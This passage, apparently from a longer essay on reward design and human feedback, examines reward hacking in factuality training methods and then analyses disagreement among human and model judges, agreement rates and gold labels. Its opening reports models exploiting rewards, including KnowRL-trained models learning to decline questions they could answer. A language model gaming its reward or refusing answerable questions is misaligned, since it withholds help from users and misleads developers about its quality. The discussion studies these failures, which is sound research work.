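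The reward gives credit for irrelevant claims, but this doesn't show that training caused them. The other methods that give long answers produced about as many. When the researchers filtered out irrelevant material, the untrained model's biographies lost an average of 1.4 supported claims and the FactGRPO model's lost 1.1. The filter was too strict, however, because when two people checked a sample of its decisions, only about 55 percent of the removals were correct. The reward also stayed flat in the researchers' training run, which was a tenth as long as the original. Whether longer training would teach a language model to exploit the reward remains an open question.

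KnowRL, another of the five methods, shows what can happen when a language model does exploit a reward. Part of its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. A language model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, if it answers, and 1 if it declines. Answering therefore earns more on average only when p is above two thirds. In several training runs, the language model learned to decline. The runs that avoided this began with ordinary training on examples.

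Amatya and colleagues also used each method's reward to score the answers from all the methods. The rewards gave conflicting scores, and one ranked the untrained model's answers above those of the model trained with it. Cronbach and Meehl would have expected different measures of factuality to agree, so at least some of these rewards must measure something other than factuality.

#### Wrong by whose purpose

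FactGRPO includes a term for relevance because it aims for factual answers that address the question. But its reward goes up when an answer wanders from the question. The reward is therefore wrong by the paper's own purpose, and anyone who shares that purpose should accept this, whatever they think about value.

The evidence doesn't show that the purpose is right. An editor compiling an encyclopedia might welcome true digressions, and for her purpose, rewarding them would not be a mistake. Similarly, a developer who wants a useful assistant sees the refusals as a failure, but someone who thinks a language model should never give medical advice may look at the same training curves and be pleased.

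Reward hacking can also lead developers to revise their purpose. They may have asked only for supported claims, then seen a page of irrelevant facts and realised they wanted relevance too. A realist may say they have noticed something about what makes an answer good, while an expressivist may say they have discovered an attitude they already had. Either way, the discovery depends on someone disliking the result. If a score rewards a prejudice that the developers and all their judges share, training will make the answers more prejudiced, and the developers will think the answers have improved.

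## Reading disagreement between judges

Two judges who compare the same pair of answers often choose differently. A developer who finds such a pair in her data may think that one judge made a mistake, or that the question has no right answer, but the bare record of their choices supports neither conclusion. The disagreement could have at least four sources:

- *A slip.* One judge reads "50 ml" as "5 ml" or clicks the wrong button, and would choose differently if she looked again.
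- *An unclear item or instruction.* The developer asks which answer about a fever is more helpful. One judge imagines a frightened parent, and the other imagines a pharmacist looking up a figure.
- *Different criteria.* Both judges imagine the parent, but one cares most about accuracy and the other about warmth.
- *The same criteria with different taste.* Both judges want the goldfish poem to be witty, but only one finds the joke about the fish's memory funny.

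Only the slip is clearly a mistake by the judge's own standard. If the instruction was unclear, the judges answered different questions, and the developer is to blame. When their criteria differ, one of them is mistaken only if some criteria are better than others. Differences of taste are the usual examples of faultless disagreement.

### Telling the sources apart

A developer can show judges the same item again, clarify the instruction, ask for reasons, or check whether the judges divide by group. She should expect roughly these results:

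| Source | Repeating the item | Clarifying the instruction | Asking for reasons | Comparing groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The verdict often changes | Little changes | The judge withdraws her verdict | No pattern |
| Unclear item or instruction | The verdict may change | Judges agree more | Judges turn out to have answered different questions | A pattern if groups read the words differently |
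| Different criteria | The verdict usually stays | Judges agree more if they adopt the developer's criteria | Judges name different features or weigh them differently | Often a pattern |
| Different taste | The verdict usually stays | Little changes | Judges name the same features but respond differently | Sometimes a pattern |

The developer can compare how often judges repeat their own verdicts with how often different judges agree. Suppose judges repeat their own verdicts on 90 percent of pairs. If slips were the only source of disagreement, two different judges would also agree on about 90 percent. If they agree on only 73 percent, they have a more lasting disagreement about roughly a fifth of the pairs.

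Dsouza and Kovatchev came close to running this test in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025). They gave 33 annotators from a graduate course 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data, with two annotators per pair. The annotators compared the answers side by side and, at a different time, rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5. When comparing answers, two annotators gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) on 59 percent of pairs. An annotator's comparison matched the verdict implied by their own ratings 60 percent of the time.

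The annotators therefore agreed with themselves hardly more often than with each other, which suggests that many of their verdicts weren't settled opinions. But the change of format could also explain some of the inconsistency, because two answers that both get a 4 count as a tie even if the annotator would prefer one when she saw them together. Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that the items that caused large disagreements in one format mostly didn't in the other. They had deliberately left "quality" undefined, so annotators may have interpreted it differently each time.

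Language models can be inconsistent judges too. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) write that the models' scores vary so much between runs that they are "almost arbitrary in the worst case".

Asking a judge the same question repeatedly doesn't expose a false belief. A parent who thinks 50 ml is a safe dose will choose the overdose every time. Asking for her reasons would reveal the belief, and a pharmacist could then correct it.

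Clarifying the instruction can raise agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference agreed with each other 61.65 percent of the time. When asked about helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00 percent of the time on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. They no longer had to weigh safety against helpfulness, so some of the earlier disagreement probably came from weighing the two differently. They still disagreed about each quality about a third of the time.

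The wording of the task matters for model judges as well. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared many designs and found that design made more difference on subjective tasks, such as rating how toxic a sentence is. A developer who sees verdicts change with the wording should check her instruction before attributing the change to the judges' taste. But she can also produce agreement by stipulating a standard, such as defining "brief" as at most 150 words.

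Comparing agreement within groups of judges to agreement across them shows how much of the disagreement follows group membership. Suppose judges come from two groups of equal size, and two chosen at random agree 73 percent of the time. If the rate is 73 percent both within and across groups, membership explains none of the disagreement. If judges always agree within their group but only 46 percent of the time across groups, membership explains all of it. Even then, one group may be wrong, as parents would be if they all disagreed with pharmacists about the dose of a medicine.

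### Two readings of 73 percent

Developers often report only a rate of agreement. In 2022 OpenAI reported that the contractors who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. Contractors who supplied no training data and hadn't taken OpenAI's screening test agreed 77.3 percent of the time. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers had agreed 73 percent of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported about 63 percent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and described this as poor.

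Suppose that two judges agree 73 percent of the time, that each pair has a better answer, and that each judge has the same chance p of choosing it. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

The solution above one half is p = (1 + √0.46)/2, or about 0.84, so each judge is right about 84 percent of the time. A perfect reward model would score only about 84 percent against one judge's labels, because it would differ from the judge whenever the judge was wrong.

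Now suppose there is no better answer. In every pair of poems, 84 percent of people prefer one and 16 percent prefer the other. The equation is the same, so two people chosen at random still agree 73 percent of the time, but nobody has made a mistake. A model that always picks the more popular poem matches a randomly chosen person's choice 84 percent of the time. Both readings predict the same agreement rate and the same best score, so nobody can tell from the agreement rate alone which is correct.

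The equation has a second solution, p = 0.16, so judges could agree 73 percent of the time about the dose even if most of them chose the overdose.

The 84 percent figure also depends on the two judges' errors being independent, and they rarely are. Suppose a confident tone leads both judges to the same wrong verdict on a fifth of the pairs. To agree 73 percent of the time overall, they need to agree on about 66 percent of the other pairs. If their errors on those pairs are independent, each judge is right on about 79 percent of them, but only 63 percent of the time overall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) is about such dependent errors among language models acting as judges.

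The calculation also assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If judges always agree on 46 percent of pairs and split evenly on the rest, two judges still agree 73 percent of the time, but no model could match a randomly chosen judge more often than that. Depending on how difficulty varies, the best possible score against one judge is between 73 and 84 percent.

With these warnings, the same calculation gives the following figures for the rates above:

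| Whose verdicts | Agreement | How often each is right, if there is a truth and errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors who supplied training data | 72.6% | 84% |
| InstructGPT contractors who supplied none | 77.3% | 87% |
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | about 63% | 75% |
| Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF*, overall preference | 61.65% | 74% |
| The same study, helpfulness only | 69.00% | 81% |

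The calculation for Anthropic is the least secure, because it treats researchers and crowdworkers as equally reliable.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a more recent test of whether assistants support their users' agency, had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 responses, with about five assessments per response. It measured agreement with a statistic called alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. The average agreement between one person and the mean of the others was 0.320, while the agreement between OpenAI's o3 and the human mean was 0.583.

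The researchers take this as evidence that the model judges well, and they tended to side with the model when they inspected disagreements. If there is a truth about these responses, averaging removes some individual errors, so o3 may be closer to the truth than most individuals are. Otherwise, o3 may just be good at predicting typical opinions. An individual with unusual opinions would agree less with the average without being a worse judge.

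### When several ratings are defensible

A judge may have to choose between two verdicts that both seem reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this *rating indeterminacy*. It causes trouble when developers want to replace human judges with a language model, because they usually combine several human ratings of each item into one "gold label" and choose the model that best matches these labels.

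Suppose 100 people must answer yes or no when asked whether a wedding joke is offensive, and 50 say yes. Perhaps half think only "yes" is reasonable and the other half think only "no" is. Or perhaps all 100 think both answers are reasonable, and each picked one arbitrarily. The votes are the same in both cases, but people disagree only in the first.

Guerdan and colleagues instead ask each rater to select *every* answer she considers reasonable, and they call these answers her response set. For each item, the developer can then calculate the share of raters who accept each answer, and choose the model whose response sets best fit those shares. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, also describes a simpler remedy for yes-or-no questions, which is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

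The change can reverse the choice of model. In the following invented case, raters who accept both answers say "no" when they have to choose:

| Raters' view of the joke | Number of raters | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 30 | Yes |
| Only "no" is reasonable | 30 | No |
| Both are reasonable | 40 | No |

The gold label is "no", by 70 votes to 30, but 70 raters also accept "yes". Suppose the developer wants to remove any joke that at least half of raters could reasonably call offensive. She should remove this one, yet the usual method favours a model that keeps it, because that model matches the gold label. The method would give a lower score to a model that accepts both answers, as the largest group of raters does, but says "yes" when forced to choose.

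Guerdan and colleagues tested the two methods on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. The model chosen by the usual method performed up to 31 percent worse than the one chosen with response sets. An earlier version of the paper reported 34 percent, based on one dataset of online comments and five models. Both figures are worst cases and assume that a model should reproduce the range of answers people find reasonable, which is a sensible target for the joke but a bad one for the dose.

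#### Many good answers and near-identical answers

A developer may be able to predict where judges will disagree. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of case: prompts that have many good answers, such as a request for a poem, and pairs of answers that paraphrase each other, whether or not the prompt has a single correct answer.

They drew 150 pairs from six datasets and asked three annotators how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. They then compared the average estimate with the share that a reward model predicted:

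| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Correlation with the annotators' estimates | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many good answers | 106 | 0.57 | 26 points |
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 16 points |
| Near-identical answers | 26 | 0.63 | 18 points |
| Clearly different answers | 124 | 0.64 | 24 points |

The model did worse on prompts with many good answers, as Padmakumar and colleagues expected. They say in their abstract that it also did badly on near-identical answers, but their figures don't support this. The correlation was almost the same as for clearly different answers, and the average error was smaller. This is probably because people split about evenly between paraphrases, and a reward model tends to give similar texts similar scores.

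To improve the predictions, the researchers had a language model cast ten artificial votes on each training pair and trained the reward model to separate two answers more widely when the votes were one-sided. The correlation rose to 0.63 for prompts with many good answers and stayed at 0.80 for single-answer prompts. But the target was a forecast by three people of how others would choose, so a closer match doesn't show that the model had learned which answers were better, or even how a real population would divide.

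### Experts who disagree with themselves

A developer might hire experts to try to avoid these problems. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts: three researchers in language technology and six people from the IT industry. The experts had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues later asked them about their backgrounds, criteria and reasons for some example scores, then tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores.

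About three months after the first round, the experts scored some proposals again. Of these scores, 37.5 percent stayed the same, 37.5 percent rose by one point, and 25 percent fell by one point. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts' standards shift over time, but an expert with fixed standards could also produce such changes if she hesitates between a 3 and a 4. The evidence is also thin, because all three shares are multiples of one eighth and so could come from as few as eight scores.

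Lin and colleagues edited the model's parameters using a description of each expert's background and a few examples of her scores. When they added the expert's own account of her criteria, the model's accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. The largest fall was from about 32 to 18 percent. They conclude that expert judgement is partly tacit, meaning that experts use knowledge they can't fully put into words. They also mention that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some may have described a tidier method than the one they used.

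Both explanations are plausible, and both give developers reason to be cautious when they ask judges why they disagreed. Two judges may give different reasons even though the same unstated impression influenced them both. But Lin and colleagues used only one editing method and one model, with 8 billion parameters, and a more capable model might have made better use of the same criteria.

Accuracy also varied between the qualities. The model matched the experts' exact scores 36 percent of the time for technical validity, 34 percent for market size and 33 percent for specificity. For competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness, it matched them 10, 6 and 4 percent of the time. Lin and colleagues explain that the first three can mostly be assessed from the proposal, while the others require outside knowledge or value judgements. Market size does not fit this explanation well, because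 elsewhere in the paper they list it among the qualities that often require both outside knowledge and value judgements.

The lowest figures probably don't measure subjectivity alone. Even on a ten-point scale, random guesses would match an expert about 10 percent of the time. A model that matches the expert only 4 percent of the time is probably giving scores that are consistently too high or too low. The difficulty of imitating an expert also doesn't measure how much experts differ. An expert with an unusual but steady standard could be hard to imitate, and nine experts who shared that standard could all be equally hard to imitate.

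### The single true label

*Truth Is a Lie* (2015), by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, argues that disagreement between annotators often carries information. If careful readers divide over what a sentence means, the sentence may be ambiguous, and the split indicates the range of reasonable interpretations. The paper criticizes the usual assumption among dataset builders that each item has one correct "gold" label, which led them to treat disagreement as a sign of careless work. It also objects to writing ever more detailed instructions to make annotators agree, because such instructions can hide the ambiguity without removing it. Lin and colleagues extend this view to experts, whose disagreements, they say, often reflect "legitimate diversity in professional judgment".

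The argument is convincing where people's interpretations help determine the right answer. If half the guests reasonably take a joke as an insult to the groom and half as a compliment, the label "harmless" misdescribes the joke. For the goldfish poems, too, recording that 60 readers chose one and 40 the other is more informative than recording only that the first one won.

But some disagreement is error. Guerdan and colleagues, who share Aroyo and Welty's doubts about gold labels, distinguish lapses of attention from real differences in how raters understand a task, and from the effects of forcing them to choose. The distinction matters because errors look like opinions in the data. Suppose 100 judges all consider a joke harmless, but ten of them click the wrong button. The record shows a 90–10 split, as it would if ten judges had been offended. A majority vote discards the ten votes in both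 cases, which is right in the first and may be unjust in the second. A developer who keeps all the votes avoids that injustice, but she may be treating ten wrong clicks as a minority's point of view. To find out, she has to show those ten judges the joke again.

Disagreement about a fact does not make the fact unclear. If parents disagree about the safe dose of a medicine, the split is still worth recording because it shows that a dangerous answer can look attractive. A dataset can record the parents' votes separately from the safe answer, and a developer who trains a reward model for medical advice should use the safe answer.
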